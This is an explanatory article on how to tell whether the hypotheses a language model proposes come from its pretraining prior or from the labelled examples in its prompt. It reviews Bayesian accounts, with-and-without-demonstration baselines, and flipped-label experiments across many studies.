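# Separating a language model's prior knowledge from what it learns from examples when it proposes a task hypothesis

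## How a model gets from examples to a stated hypothesis

A task hypothesis is a rule, in words or in code, for how the inputs of a task relate to their labels. Examples include "Reviews that praise the hotel are positive" and a few lines of Python that turn a noun into its plural. A large language model that is shown a dozen labelled hotel reviews and asked what sets the positive ones apart will produce a fluent answer in seconds. That answer may be based on the dozen reviews, on what the model already knew about hotel reviews, or on both, and the wording rarely shows which. The difference matters most to people who use models to find something new in their data, because a rule that was already common knowledge adds little.

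### Pretraining, the prompt and in-context learning

Most of what a model knows before it sees any examples comes from pretraining. Developers run the model over a very large amount of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The text includes many hotel reviews, and a model that predicts them well has picked up how satisfied and angry guests write, even though no one defined a hotel review for it. Most developers then train the model further to follow instructions.

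After training, the model's weights stay fixed, and a user steers it through the prompt, the text it reads before it writes. Liu, Yu and He (2024), in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, describe the usual parts of a prompt that asks for hypotheses. It opens with a task description, which names the subject and the job, such as finding what marks truthful hotel reviews, along with requirements for the hypotheses. Next come the demonstrations, which are labeled examples (30 in the standard version, sorted into a positive and a negative group), and then the formatting instructions. The task description calls up the model's background knowledge, while the demonstrations supply actual pairings of input and label. When a prompt contains both, they note, the origin of a hypothesis "often remains unclear", and in their own experiments removing the demonstrations made the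 hypotheses only slightly worse.

Demonstrations work through in-context learning, in which the model's behaviour changes but its weights do not. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which OpenAI's GPT-3 saw "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and the unfinished "Marie Curie was". It put its highest probability on "Polish", although the prompt never mentions Poland. The two demonstrations only narrowed down which of the many facts about Curie was relevant. This is called task recognition, because the demonstrations identify a task the model already knows. In task learning, the model picks up a relation that is new to it. A post from the Stanford AI Lab describes a prompt that paired sports with animals and vegetables with sports, an arbitrary scheme that GPT-3 applied almost perfectly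 to new words.

### Asking for the rule

In all of this, the model only labels a new case. Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) made the first clear request for the rule itself, in *Instruction Induction*. Their prompt begins "I gave a friend an instruction and five inputs" and continues with a statement that the friend wrote an output for each. It then lists the five pairs and ends with "The instruction was", which the model has to complete. They tried this on 24 tasks, from copying the first letter of a word to judging the sentiment of film reviews, with 100 different sets of five demonstrations for each task.

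The induced instructions were scored by execution accuracy, which is the average score a model gets on the task when it receives the instruction and a fresh input, with no demonstrations. Instructions from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, averaged 43.6, or 65.7 percent of the 66.4 averaged by instructions that people wrote from the same kind of prompt. The original GPT-3 reached 9.8 percent of the human score and often wrote no instruction at all (a common completion was "The friend's output was:"). No smaller version of either model scored above 9.

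In 2022, stating a rule took the largest instruction-tuned model available, but much smaller models can do it now. In *StrategyBench*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, write a rule from three demonstrations, and had the still smaller Qwen3-4B apply the rule without seeing the demonstrations. Compared with answering directly from the examples, this raised accuracy on logic tasks from 11 percent to 39 percent but lowered it on numerical tasks from 34 percent to 16 percent. Once the applying model also reasoned step by step, adding the rule helped in all six categories of task. Qwen3-14B, the largest rule-writer in the comparison, produced the best-written text, but the 8B model's rules often worked better. Tan and colleagues deliberately picked tasks that need little outside knowledge, so their figures mostly measure how well models read examples,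 and much less what happens when the subject is familiar.

### Origin, truth and use

People often confuse three questions about a stated rule: where it came from, whether it is true of the data, and whether the model follows it when labelling new cases. Answering one doesn't settle the others. "Praise means positive" may come entirely from background knowledge and still hold for every review in the collection. A rule drawn directly from the demonstrations may be false because six reviews happened to share an incidental feature. A model may also write down a rule about prices but continue to label by praise.

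In the plural task in *Instruction Induction*, InstructGPT's most common instruction was to add an "s" to the end of each word. The model could have inferred this rule from five regular plurals or recalled it from a schoolbook, and it is unclear which it did. The rule is false of the data, which include nouns with other plurals, and the model did not follow it when given the word "life", for which it wrote "lives". The instruction still scored well because the model applying it supplied the missing grammar from its own knowledge. A false rule can therefore have high execution accuracy. In the task of putting sentences into the passive, by contrast, InstructGPT could do the task from demonstrations, but 98 percent of its instructions merely said to reverse subject and object, which turns "The authors supported the scientist" into "The scientist supported the authors".

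More than one hypothesis can be true of the same data. Honovich and colleagues give the single demonstration "The coffee is too hot", with the output "The, too, hot". Either of two rules fits: list the words containing a T, or list the words of three letters. Researchers need further examples to tell such rules apart, so they test hypotheses on held-out data, which they kept out of the proposal step. They can also choose identifying demonstrations, a set of examples that only one of the hypotheses under consideration fits.

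In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) did the latter for 48 artificial rules, each combining a few attributes that could be low, medium or high. They tested four open models from 2024 and early 2025, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models often labelled new cases accurately but stated the wrong rule, typically by including irrelevant attributes or allowing too many levels. Ambiguity does not explain these errors, because the models saw 100 or 200 labelled cases, enough to exclude every other rule of the same form. Predicting labels and explaining them are different abilities, so accurate labelling is weak evidence that the accompanying explanation is correct.

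### The Bayesian account

Researchers usually describe the mixture of background knowledge and demonstrations with Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis h and demonstrations D,

P(h | D) ∝ P(h) × P(D | h).

The prior, P(h), is the probability the model assigns to h based on pretraining and the task description, before any demonstrations. The likelihood, P(D | h), is how probable the demonstrations would be if h were the rule. The posterior, P(h | D), is the product of the two, rescaled so that the posteriors of all hypotheses sum to one. A hypothesis can therefore have the highest posterior because the demonstrations favour it, or because its prior was so much higher than the others that the demonstrations did not make up the difference.

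Xie and colleagues were the first to interpret in-context learning this way, according to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023). They argue that because a pretraining document tends to stay one kind of thing, such as a biography or a page of financial news, a model predicts the next word better if it infers which kind it is reading. They call this hidden kind a concept. Given a prompt, the model similarly infers the concept that the demonstrations share, and its prediction is an average over concepts, weighted by their posterior probability. As demonstrations accumulate, the weight of each wrong concept shrinks roughly exponentially relative to the right one, until the prediction depends only on the right one.

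The Stanford AI Lab post calls this "locating" a concept that the model has already learned. On this view, the inputs, the set of possible labels, the format, and the pairing of inputs with labels are all evidence. A task description is especially direct evidence. The definition above instead includes it in the prior, which gives the same result because under Bayes' rule the posterior after one piece of evidence becomes the prior for the next.

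The proof applies to an idealised setting in which documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, simple processes that step between unseen states and emit a token at each step. The right concept must be in the pretraining mixture, and each example must carry more signal about it than the noise that comes from stringing unrelated examples together. The accompanying experiments used small networks and synthetic text. The theory describes how the model predicts the next label by averaging over concepts. Writing a hypothesis instead requires choosing one concept and putting it into words, and nothing in the proof guarantees that the resulting sentence matches the average.

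### Two rules for hotel reviews

Suppose a model could infer either of two rules from its examples, "praise means positive" or "mentions a price means positive". Pretraining favours the praise rule at odds of 19 to 1, so that rule starts with a probability of 95 percent and the price rule with 5 percent. Suppose also that the labels are slightly noisy, so the correct rule predicts a review's label nine times in ten.

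The next review complains about the room, mentions that it cost $200, and has the label "positive". That label had a probability of 0.9 under the price rule and 0.1 under the praise rule, so the review shifts the odds toward the price rule by a factor of 9. The 19 to 1 odds for the praise rule drop to 19/9, or about 2.1 to 1. A second review of this sort changes the odds to 81 to 19, or about 4.3 to 1, in favour of the price rule, so two examples have overturned a strong prior.

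A warm review that mentions a price and has the label "positive" does not change the odds between the two rules. Both rules gave that label a probability of 0.9, so the ratio is 1 and the odds would still be 19 to 1 after two hundred such reviews.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use the same calculation in logarithms:

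log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio.

In base-10 logarithms, the praise rule starts 1.28 ahead, and each review on which the rules disagree reduces that lead by 0.95. The contributions of prior knowledge and the examples are now two terms in a sum, and at least in principle one can estimate them separately.

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) ran a very similar test on two GPT-3 models in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. All 16 demonstrations in a prompt fitted two rules at once. In one version, the reviews labelled 1 were favourable and about films, and those labelled 0 were unfavourable and about restaurants. The models were then tested on reviews where the rules disagreed, such as praise for a restaurant. Both models generally followed sentiment, including when the rival rule was based on length or a word like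 "food". Swapping in demonstrations that fitted only the rival rule made the models follow it more often on average across tasks, but the instruction-tuned model kept to sentiment even when given direct evidence for a rule about punctuation. Either the prior odds in favour of sentiment were well above 19 to 1 or each contrary example counted for less than 9 to 1, and the labels from one such test are not enough to tell which.

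### How literally to take the account

Models often behave as the formula predicts. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their equation to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and its predictions for held-out conditions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98. They had to amend the equation to let evidence grow more slowly than the number of demonstrations. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested models on coin flips, where the correct posterior is easy to compute. The models began with a bias towards heads, and those without instruction tuning largely ignored a sentence in the prompt that stated the coin's true bias. When shown a run of flips, the models updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires, except that they gave older flips less weight. Gupta and colleagues say they are "not claiming that LLMs themselves are explicitly Bayesian".

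There is also direct evidence against the view that in-context learning is Bayesian. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property, which every Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the examples carries no information. A model can predict the next case immediately, or it can first generate further cases, read them, and then predict. Averaged over many runs, the two predictions should agree, because the generated cases add no information. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this property in some settings, with predictions drifting as the model generated more cases. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, found nearly the opposite pattern on multiple-choice questions, where Llama-3.1-8B's predictions drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Predictions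 must settle for the property to hold, but settling does not prove that it holds.

Models report more accurate posteriors when they reason before answering, at least when asked to calculate them. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models the full prior and likelihoods for invented classes of protein, then compared the posteriors they reported with the exact ones. Without reasoning, all five models were far off. With it, the three that had a reasoning mode came close, and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on a harder version with no exact formula once it could run code. These models were given every term in the calculation. A model asked about hotel reviews is not, and the results don't show whether it does anything comparable.

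Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied the internals of a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B that earlier researchers had trained to imitate an ideal Bayesian adviser on flights. The model chose the same flight as the adviser 84 percent of the time, and the researchers could decode approximately the right beliefs from its middle layers. When they inserted different beliefs there, its recommendations changed only partly to match. Even a model trained for this purpose met the stricter tests only in part, so it would be rash to assume that ordinary models compute posteriors. The Bayesian account often describes behaviour well, but nobody has shown that it describes the mechanism.

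Whatever the mechanism, a reader can mistake a model's prior knowledge for something it learned from the examples. Suppose a model is given twenty hotel reviews in which every satisfied guest mentions the price and no dissatisfied guest does. Asked for the rule, the model writes that positive reviews are the ones that contain praise. Because this rule fits all twenty reviews and appears directly below them, a reader will naturally take it for a summary of what they have in common. But a rule based on price fits the reviews equally well, so the model's preference for praise was there before it read them, and it may in effect have had its explanation ready in advance.

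## Asking for hypotheses with and without the examples

To check whether the model could have proposed its explanation without the twenty reviews, we can remove them and ask again. The hypotheses it proposes from the rest of the prompt are the prior-only baseline. If they include the rule about praise, the model did not need the reviews to write it. A rule about prices that appears only when the reviews are in the prompt probably came from them.

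Models can propose hypotheses without labelled data. In *Large Language Models are Zero Shot Hypothesis Proposers* (2023), Qi and colleagues gave models background passages from medical papers and asked for the hypothesis that went with each. It is harder to tell how much labelled examples add when a model also has them.

### Five tasks and three methods

Liu, Yu and He tested this on three models in their study of model priors, posted in December 2024 and published at EMNLP in November 2025. They used five classification tasks, each with two classes of equal size, so random guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. The models had to propose features that identify truthful (rather than invented) hotel reviews, unhealthy online comments, funny Reddit posts, chest X-rays that show pneumonia, and questions about images that lead a model to report an object that is not there. The researchers ran most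 of the experiments on OpenAI's GPT-4o and repeated the simplest version on Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-72B and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Direct prompting shows the model 30 demonstrations once and asks for five hypotheses. Iterative refinement starts from five such hypotheses. For three rounds, it ranks the hypotheses by their accuracy on a validation set (labelled cases set aside for this purpose) and returns the ranking to the model along with the demonstrations. HypoGeniC uses 50 demonstrations and writes new hypotheses from the cases that the current hypotheses get wrong. Liu, Yu and He ran each method with and without demonstrations. They then had a model label several hundred held-out cases according to either one hypothesis or several together.

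The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy in percent, averaged over the five tasks.

| Method | Best hypothesis, without | Best hypothesis, with | Average of five, without | Average of five, with | Several together, without | Several together, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 68.62 | 68.56 | 62.12 | 62.72 | 66.32 | 65.74 |
| Iterative refinement | 70.38 | 70.20 | 66.76 | 66.68 | 67.90 | 68.50 |
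| HypoGeniC | 68.66 | 67.18 | 63.76 | 63.04 | 66.18 | 65.18 |

The demonstrations never changed the figure by more than 1.5 points, and in most cases the hypotheses written without them did slightly better. The other two models gave similar results. Qwen2-VL's best hypotheses scored 64.98 without demonstrations and 63.80 with them, and Gemini's scored 64.40 without and 64.08 with (on four tasks, because safety filters blocked the one about images). Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10 to 100 brought no improvement on the jokes or the X-rays.

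The differences on individual tasks are larger, but they cancel out in the averages. With direct prompting, demonstrations raised the average accuracy of hypotheses about unhealthy comments from 63.2 to 66.9 percent and lowered it for pneumonia from 72.4 to 69.7. With iterative refinement, they raised the accuracy of the best hypothesis about jokes from 67.0 to 69.8 and lowered it for image questions from 66.9 to 63.7. HypoGeniC's shortfall comes mostly from hotel reviews, where its best hypothesis scored 69.2 without demonstrations and 62.4 with them. The 62.4 has a standard deviation of 5.1 over three runs, so a single bad run could account for much of the gap. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty, since an accuracy near 69 percent on 500 test reviews has a standard error of about two points.

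Quality ratings also slightly favoured the hypotheses written without demonstrations. A language model scored them at 4.01 out of 5 for helpfulness and 2.67 for novelty, against 3.95 and 2.45 for those written with demonstrations. Nine people also compared random pairs on three tasks. For hotel reviews, they preferred the hypothesis written without demonstrations in 43.0 percent of comparisons and the other in 34.1 percent, and found the rest too close to call. The margins were smaller for jokes (41.5 to 37.1) and comments (37.8 to 34.8). These ratings are weak evidence about anything except how a hypothesis reads, because someone who has seen only a few sample reviews judges a hypothesis largely by whether it sounds right. The hypotheses that sound right to people are probably the ones already in a model's prior knowledge.

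### What happened when the labels were wrong

Liu, Yu and He then kept the demonstrations but changed their labels, as other researchers had done to test predictions. GPT-4o received demonstrations with correct, flipped or random labels, or only the positive or only the negative examples. On most tasks, accuracy stayed within 3 points of its level without demonstrations. The exception was hotel reviews with flipped labels, where accuracy fell by about 4.5 points. Positive examples alone gave higher accuracy than no examples on three tasks, but none of those differences was close to statistically significant.

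If GPT-4o had fully followed the flipped labels, it would have described the invented reviews as the truthful ones, and a rule that had been right 68 percent of the time would have been right 32 percent of the time. But the best hypotheses under flipped labels still averaged 65.15 percent accuracy, so GPT-4o clearly did not adopt the reversed rules wholesale.

The labels still affected the model's hypotheses, however. Flipping them lowered the score by 3.4 points relative to correct labels, while removing the demonstrations altogether had not lowered it. The 3.4-point drop occurred when the prompt sorted the examples into two groups under headings. When the prompt listed each example with its own label beside it, flipping the labels lowered the score of the best hypotheses only from 67.88 to 67.49.

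Average accuracy can also stay level while many individual predictions change. To count the changes, Liu, Yu and He borrowed two measures from *StraGo* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a method for improving prompts automatically. Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether a revised prompt breaks cases that the old one handled. On a set of medical exam questions, a rival method fixed 90 wrong answers but broke 95 right ones, so accuracy fell only slightly.

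For relabelling, let y be the true label of a test case x. Let c(x) be the label the model predicts using hypotheses from correctly labelled demonstrations, and f(x) the label it predicts using hypotheses from flipped ones. With # standing for the number of test cases that meet a condition,

adverse correction rate = #[c(x) = y and f(x) ≠ y] / #[c(x) = y]

beneficial correction rate = #[c(x) ≠ y and f(x) = y] / #[c(x) ≠ y]

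Suppose the hypotheses from correct labels give the right prediction for 60 of 100 reviews. Switching to the hypotheses from flipped labels makes 20 of those 60 predictions wrong and 20 of the other 40 right. The adverse rate is 20/60, or 0.33, and the beneficial rate is 20/40, or 0.50. Accuracy stays at 60 percent, although 40 of the 100 predictions have changed. Both rates would be 0 if flipping the labels had no effect and 1 if it exactly reversed the rule.

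Flipping the labels changed few predictions on four of the five tasks, but nearly half on hotel reviews. Two unrelated sets of hypotheses with accuracies of 65 and 60 percent would disagree on 47 percent of reviews if their errors were independent (0.65 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.60). So the flipped labels may well have replaced GPT-4o's hypotheses about hotel reviews with different ones, though they do not seem to have reversed them. That is hard to reconcile with Liu, Yu and He's statement that the prior is "too strong to be overridden". Settling this would require knowing how many predictions change between two runs that both have correct labels but different sampled reviews.

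Hotel reviews may have been the exception because the model started with only a weak idea of what an invented review looks like. When it labeled the reviews without a hypothesis, it was right 51.4 percent of the time, barely better than chance and the lowest figure of the five tasks. For unhealthy comments it was right 67.5 percent of the time. Bayes' rule predicts that examples change a weak prior more easily than a strong one.

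The last of these tests was a small case study on positive sentiment. GPT-4o saw six demonstrations labelled positive, but between zero and five of them were actually negative. It had to state a hypothesis about positive sentiment and list the demonstrations that supported it. Over 50 runs at each setting, it consistently left out the mislabelled ones. When five of the six were mislabelled, it cited one supporting example on average, which matches the number of correctly labelled ones.

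Liu, Yu and He present this as a sign that the model relies on its prior and ignores the pattern in the demonstrations. The hypothesis did not follow the labels, but to leave out exactly the mislabelled reviews, the model had to read all six and compare each with what it knew about sentiment. The prompt had also named the subject, and a person asked to describe positive sentiment would assume that a furious review had been included by mistake.

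### What equal accuracy can hide

They conclude that the prior dominates hypothesis generation. The accuracy figures support the narrower claim that, on these tasks and for these 2024 models, a few dozen demonstrations did little to make the hypotheses more useful for classification. The demonstrations could still have changed the content of the hypotheses, since very different hypotheses can be equally useful.

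Randomly chosen pairs of hypotheses from the study illustrate this. For funny posts, GPT-4o proposed unexpected punchlines and twists without demonstrations, and wordplay and double meanings with them. For pneumonia, it proposed fluid around the lungs without demonstrations, and air-filled airways visible against cloudy lung tissue with them. For hotel reviews, it proposed almost word for word the same hypothesis both times, that truthful reviews mention both good and bad aspects of the stay. The pairs show that the content can change, which a table of accuracies would not reveal, but one pair per task is too few to show how often it does.

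Where the true rule is known, researchers can score content directly. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HypoBench*, a benchmark of 12 task domains, do so with a hypothesis discovery rate:

discovery rate = share of true features found × correctness of the stated relationships

A model that finds two of four relevant features, and states the relationship correctly for one of the two, scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. On a dataset about marine sites, where daily sunlight rises with water clarity and falls with cloud, GPT-4o-mini under direct prompting scored 0.625 both with and without examples, but its prediction error was 0.448 with examples and 0.306 without. The benchmark's creators warn that correctness was hard to judge on this dataset. Even so, the correctness score and the prediction error can disagree, in either direction.

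A deeper problem arises when the prior and the data agree. Suppose GPT-4o would propose "truthful reviews mention good and bad points" without seeing any examples, and the 30 reviews support that hypothesis. When given the reviews, the model might have ignored them (neglect), or it might have used them and found that they confirmed its prior (redundancy). Removing the reviews leaves the hypothesis unchanged in both cases, so the with-and-without test shows that the examples weren't needed but doesn't show whether the model used them.

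*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) gives an example from another field. A language model proposes how a small simulated environment works, and the method refines the proposal against recorded behaviour. In one environment, a gripper moves along a row, and the proposal had to specify whether it stops at the edge or reappears at the other end. None of the 780 recorded steps pushed the gripper against the edge, so the data fitted both versions. Eight of ten runs still recovered the environment's conventions exactly. The paper does not count this as learning from data, because the prior may simply favour a gripper that stops.

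In the same paper, refinement barely improved results on the gripper environment, where the model's initial proposal was already good. On two environments where the initial proposals were poor, refinement raised the share of games won from 8 to 83 percent in one and from 5 to 80 percent in the other. A test on the gripper alone would therefore have led to the conclusion that data hardly matter.

Something similar may explain why *HypoBench* found larger effects than Liu, Yu and He. It ran the same comparison on seven real tasks, including predicting which of two headlines gets more clicks and which papers attract citations. On test data from a new source, adding examples to a direct prompt raised accuracy from 62.4 to 66.1 percent for GPT-4o-mini, from 62.8 to 68.2 for Llama-3.1-70B, and from 63.4 to 74.5 for Qwen-2.5-72B. Accuracy fell slightly, from 62.9 to 61.6, for a version of Llama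 trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. With HypoGeniC, all four models scored at least 7 points higher than without examples. The cause of the disagreement is uncertain because the two studies used different models and share only one task, hotel reviews. Still, the finding that examples add nothing does not hold for real tasks in general.

The examples also seemed to make hypotheses less predictable. GPT-4o, given the existing literature, rated direct-prompt hypotheses more novel than prior-only ones for three of the four models, and less plausible for three of the four. Liu, Yu and He's study found the opposite ranking for novelty.

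Thirty examples in a prompt may be a poor way to convey what a dataset contains. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, returned to the Chicago hotel reviews with a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It proposed patterns from prior knowledge alone, from 60 sampled reviews, or from 30 words that a simple statistical classifier had found to be predictive. The word-based patterns were the most useful for spotting fakes, though part of that advantage may be unfair because the words came from the same collection used for the test. The classifier, which only weighed individual words, scored 0.88, compared with 0.66 for Haiku with the word-based patterns, so the reviews hold a good deal of information that none of the hypotheses captured.

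### How clean the baseline was

Of the three methods that Liu, Yu and He compared, only direct prompting has a version that relies on prior knowledge alone. In iterative refinement "without demonstrations", the model was given no labelled cases, but it was given each hypothesis's validation accuracy, which comes from labelled cases. HypoGeniC without demonstrations also ranked hypotheses by scores that depend on labelled data. This feedback appears to have helped, since the average hypothesis without demonstrations scored 62.12 under direct prompting and 66.76 under refinement. Liu, Yu and He acknowledge that data still help to select hypotheses, and the gain of 4.6 points is bigger than any overall effect they found from putting examples in the prompt.

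Picking the best of five hypotheses to report also requires labels. When GPT-4o was prompted directly, without demonstrations, its hypotheses about hotel reviews averaged 57.0 percent, and the best reached 69.1 percent. Someone with no labelled reviews would have had no way to tell which of the five was best.

The two prompts also differed in wording beyond the examples themselves. For the task about image questions, the prompt with examples described the model as an analyst of model behaviour. The prompt without them described it as an expert in "detecting and preventing hallucinations", which is a stronger cue to recall what people have written on the subject. The hotel prompt with examples asked for patterns "across the provided reviews", while the one without asked for patterns "across common truthful reviews". Removing the examples requires some rewording, but the role assigned to the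 model could have stayed the same.

Liu, Yu and He set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, close to zero so that others could reproduce the results. Without demonstrations, the prompt is the same every time, so Qwen2-VL's repeated runs scored identically on every task. These runs amount to one draw from the prior. They don't show what else the model would have proposed with more randomness, which one needs to know before crediting a hypothesis to the examples.

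The model that applies a hypothesis can make up for a bad one with its own knowledge, as the rule about adding an "s" to nouns showed. If it did so here, good and bad hypotheses would score alike, and the demonstrations would seem useless however much they contributed. In tests by Liu, Yu and He, though, the model evidently did follow the hypotheses it received. It was more accurate with the best hypotheses than with none on all five tasks, by 18 points on hotel reviews. Deliberately bad hypotheses lowered its accuracy to around 50 percent or below. The rule that truthful reviews contain only positive words, for example, scored 41.6 percent.

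For the remaining check, they removed the subject from the labelling prompt. They no longer told the model that the question was about pneumonia or deception, and asked only whether an image or text matched a given pattern. The overall averages for the best hypotheses were again close, at 66.9 percent without demonstrations and 66.0 with them, but the results for individual tasks differed more. Hypotheses about image questions scored 63.1 without demonstrations and 57.5 with them, while those about pneumonia scored 75.6 without and 80.8 with. The 80.8 is the highest accuracy in the study. It has no reported margin of error, so it may be due to chance, but the table is still weak further evidence that examples make no difference.

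### Running the test well

Most of these problems are easy to fix. The two prompts should be identical except for the demonstrations, and the baseline should receive no validation scores. The researcher should run the model many times in each condition at an ordinary temperature, with a fresh sample of demonstrations for each run that includes them. The researcher can then compare the difference between the two conditions with the variation among runs within each condition, and report each task separately.

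Repeated runs also let the researcher compare the content of the hypotheses, by grouping those that name the same feature and direction and counting how often each group appears. If a rule about prices appears in 15 of 20 runs with the reviews and in none of 20 without them, the reviews are very probably responsible. Still, zero in 20 is compatible with the model proposing the rule without the reviews in up to about 14 percent of runs. Zero in 100 lowers that limit to about 3 percent. If a rule appears equally often in both conditions, the model may have ignored the reviews, or the reviews may have supported a rule it would have proposed anyway, and more runs will not show which.

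Some researchers have begun to apply this standard to tools that claim to explain a model's behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), the researchers described behaviours that such tools had helped to explain, left out the causes, and asked each model ten times for its five best hypotheses about the cause. The paper sets a high bar for a useful discovery, which must be an unexpected behaviour whose cause a frontier model cannot roughly guess in 10 to 100 attempts.

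To tell whether a model's hypotheses draw on more than its prior knowledge, we can compare them with hypotheses that the same model writes without data. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, Sengupta, Marini and colleagues (2026) describe ExperiGen, a system that proposes hypotheses and tests them statistically on data. On deceptive hotel reviews, GPT-4o was right 78 percent of the time with ExperiGen's hypotheses and 65 percent with no hypotheses or examples. Sengupta and colleagues infer from such gains across tasks that the hypotheses offer something beyond the model's prior knowledge. But Liu, Yu and He found on the same subject that hypotheses written from prior knowledge alone also beat having no hypothesis, so a gain over no hypotheses isn't enough to show this.

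The best remedy for redundancy is to choose tasks where the prior is known to be wrong or useless, so that a correct hypothesis almost certainly comes from the data. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) does this with the OpenHypBench benchmark, which takes public datasets, keeps their familiar variable names, and generates new observations from 351 planted mechanisms. What a model remembers about the real variables therefore no longer guarantees a correct answer.

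*HypoBench* also has planted rules, and its prior-only scores vary widely by task. Without examples, the models recovered less than 20 percent of the rules for predicting votes and personal preferences, but more than half of the simplest rules for college admissions, where good grades help. *HypoBench* also inverts the admissions rules, so that students with an F in maths get in. Using HypoGeniC, all of the four models except GPT-4o-mini still found the inverted rules when these were simple. With more complicated inverted rules, the average discovery rate fell below 15 percent. So most of these models could learn from examples that contradicted their prior knowledge if the rule was simple enough.

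## Relabelling the examples

If a model gives the same answers after the demonstrations are removed, it may have ignored them, or they may have confirmed its prior knowledge. Researchers can tell these cases apart by keeping the demonstrations and changing their labels. The model's answers should change to match the new labels if it uses them, and will stay the same if it ignores them. Nearly all of this research tests prediction, in which the model labels a new case after seeing the relabelled examples but does not state a rule.

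### Random, abstract and correct labels

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, devised the standard way to separate task recognition from task learning. By their definition, a model that only recognises the task predicts a label y for a new input x such that

p(y | x, pairs) = p(y | x, inputs, labels).

On the left side of the equation, the model is given the demonstrations as pairs. On the right side, it is given the same inputs and labels in two separate sets, with no record of which label went with which input. A set of film reviews and a set of labels reading "positive" and "negative" are enough to show that the task is to judge sentiment, and a model that can already judge sentiment doesn't need the pairs. If the two sides differ, the model's output depends on the pairing, as task learning requires.

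The test has three conditions.

| Condition | Labels on the film reviews | What the model can use |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "positive" for praise, "negative" for complaints | The pairs, the familiar label words and its prior |
| Random | "positive" or "negative", drawn by chance | The familiar label words and its prior |
| Abstract | "0" for one class and "1" for the other | The pairs, with no label words or task description to name the subject |

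In the abstract condition, each prompt had a new random assignment of symbols to classes, because the model tended to associate even "0" with "negative" before seeing any examples.

Pan and colleagues ran the test on 16 classification datasets with GPT-3 and with Meta's LLaMA and OPT, at sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly level as the models grew and as the number of demonstrations rose. The smallest GPT-3, given eight demonstrations, beat chance by about 10 points. With abstract labels, small models mostly did worse than with random ones, and extra demonstrations did not help them, but the largest models improved steeply as demonstrations were added. Among these, GPT-3 and OPT needed only 16 demonstrations to match their accuracy with correct labels, while LLaMA did not reach its own. The improvement was smaller on harder tasks,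 such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Pan and colleagues conclude that models of any size can recognise a task, but that learning a new one requires a large model and many examples.

Neither condition perfectly isolates the ability it is meant to measure. A large model that learns from pairs will also pick up accidental patterns in random labels, which lowers its score, so recognition could be improving even though the score stays level. Abstract labels also leave the inputs recognizable. A model that sees film reviews labelled 0 and 1 may guess that they are sorted by sentiment, because people often sort reviews that way. It then needs the pairs only to learn which symbol means praise. Pan and colleagues concede that mapping the examples back to a familiar concept could count as an advanced form of recognition.

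### Flipped and meaningless labels

Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, used labels that contradicted the models' prior knowledge. They gave models from OpenAI and Google 16 demonstrations per class on six two-class tasks, flipped a growing share of the demonstration labels, and scored the models' answers against the true labels. They took a score below 50 percent to mean that the demonstrations had overridden the prior.

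The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 percent when the examples had correct labels to 22.5 percent when all the labels were flipped. Small models barely changed their answers. Even the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 dropped only to about chance, so the flipped labels cancelled its prior but didn't reverse its answers. When Wei and colleagues used the meaningless labels "Foo" and "Bar" instead, large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost a lot. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM was near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above it at 540 billion.

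Instruction tuning made the models better at learning from input-label pairs, but it increased their reliance on the labels' usual meanings even more. With meaningless labels, the tuned version of the smallest PaLM scored 9.6 points higher than the untuned version. When the labels were flipped, no tuned PaLM fell below chance, while an untuned one fell to 31 percent.

The odds from the hotel reviews help to explain why flipped labels are harder to learn than meaningless ones. If "Foo" is equally likely to mean praise or complaint, two examples that each count 9 to 1 for one meaning bring the odds to 81 to 1 in its favour. If the model starts out at 1,000 to 1 that "positive" means praise, two such examples of the flipped meaning still leave the usual one ahead by about 12 to 1, and it takes four to make the flipped meaning more likely. The result of a flipped-label test thus depends on the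 strength of the prior and the number of examples as well as on the model's ability to learn.

### An override rate of exactly zero

Researchers still disagree about whether small models can follow flipped labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks and reported an override rate of exactly zero for every model and task. The paper concludes that pretraining fixes the meanings of label words so firmly that a few demonstrations can refine the model's existing classifier but can't change what its labels mean.

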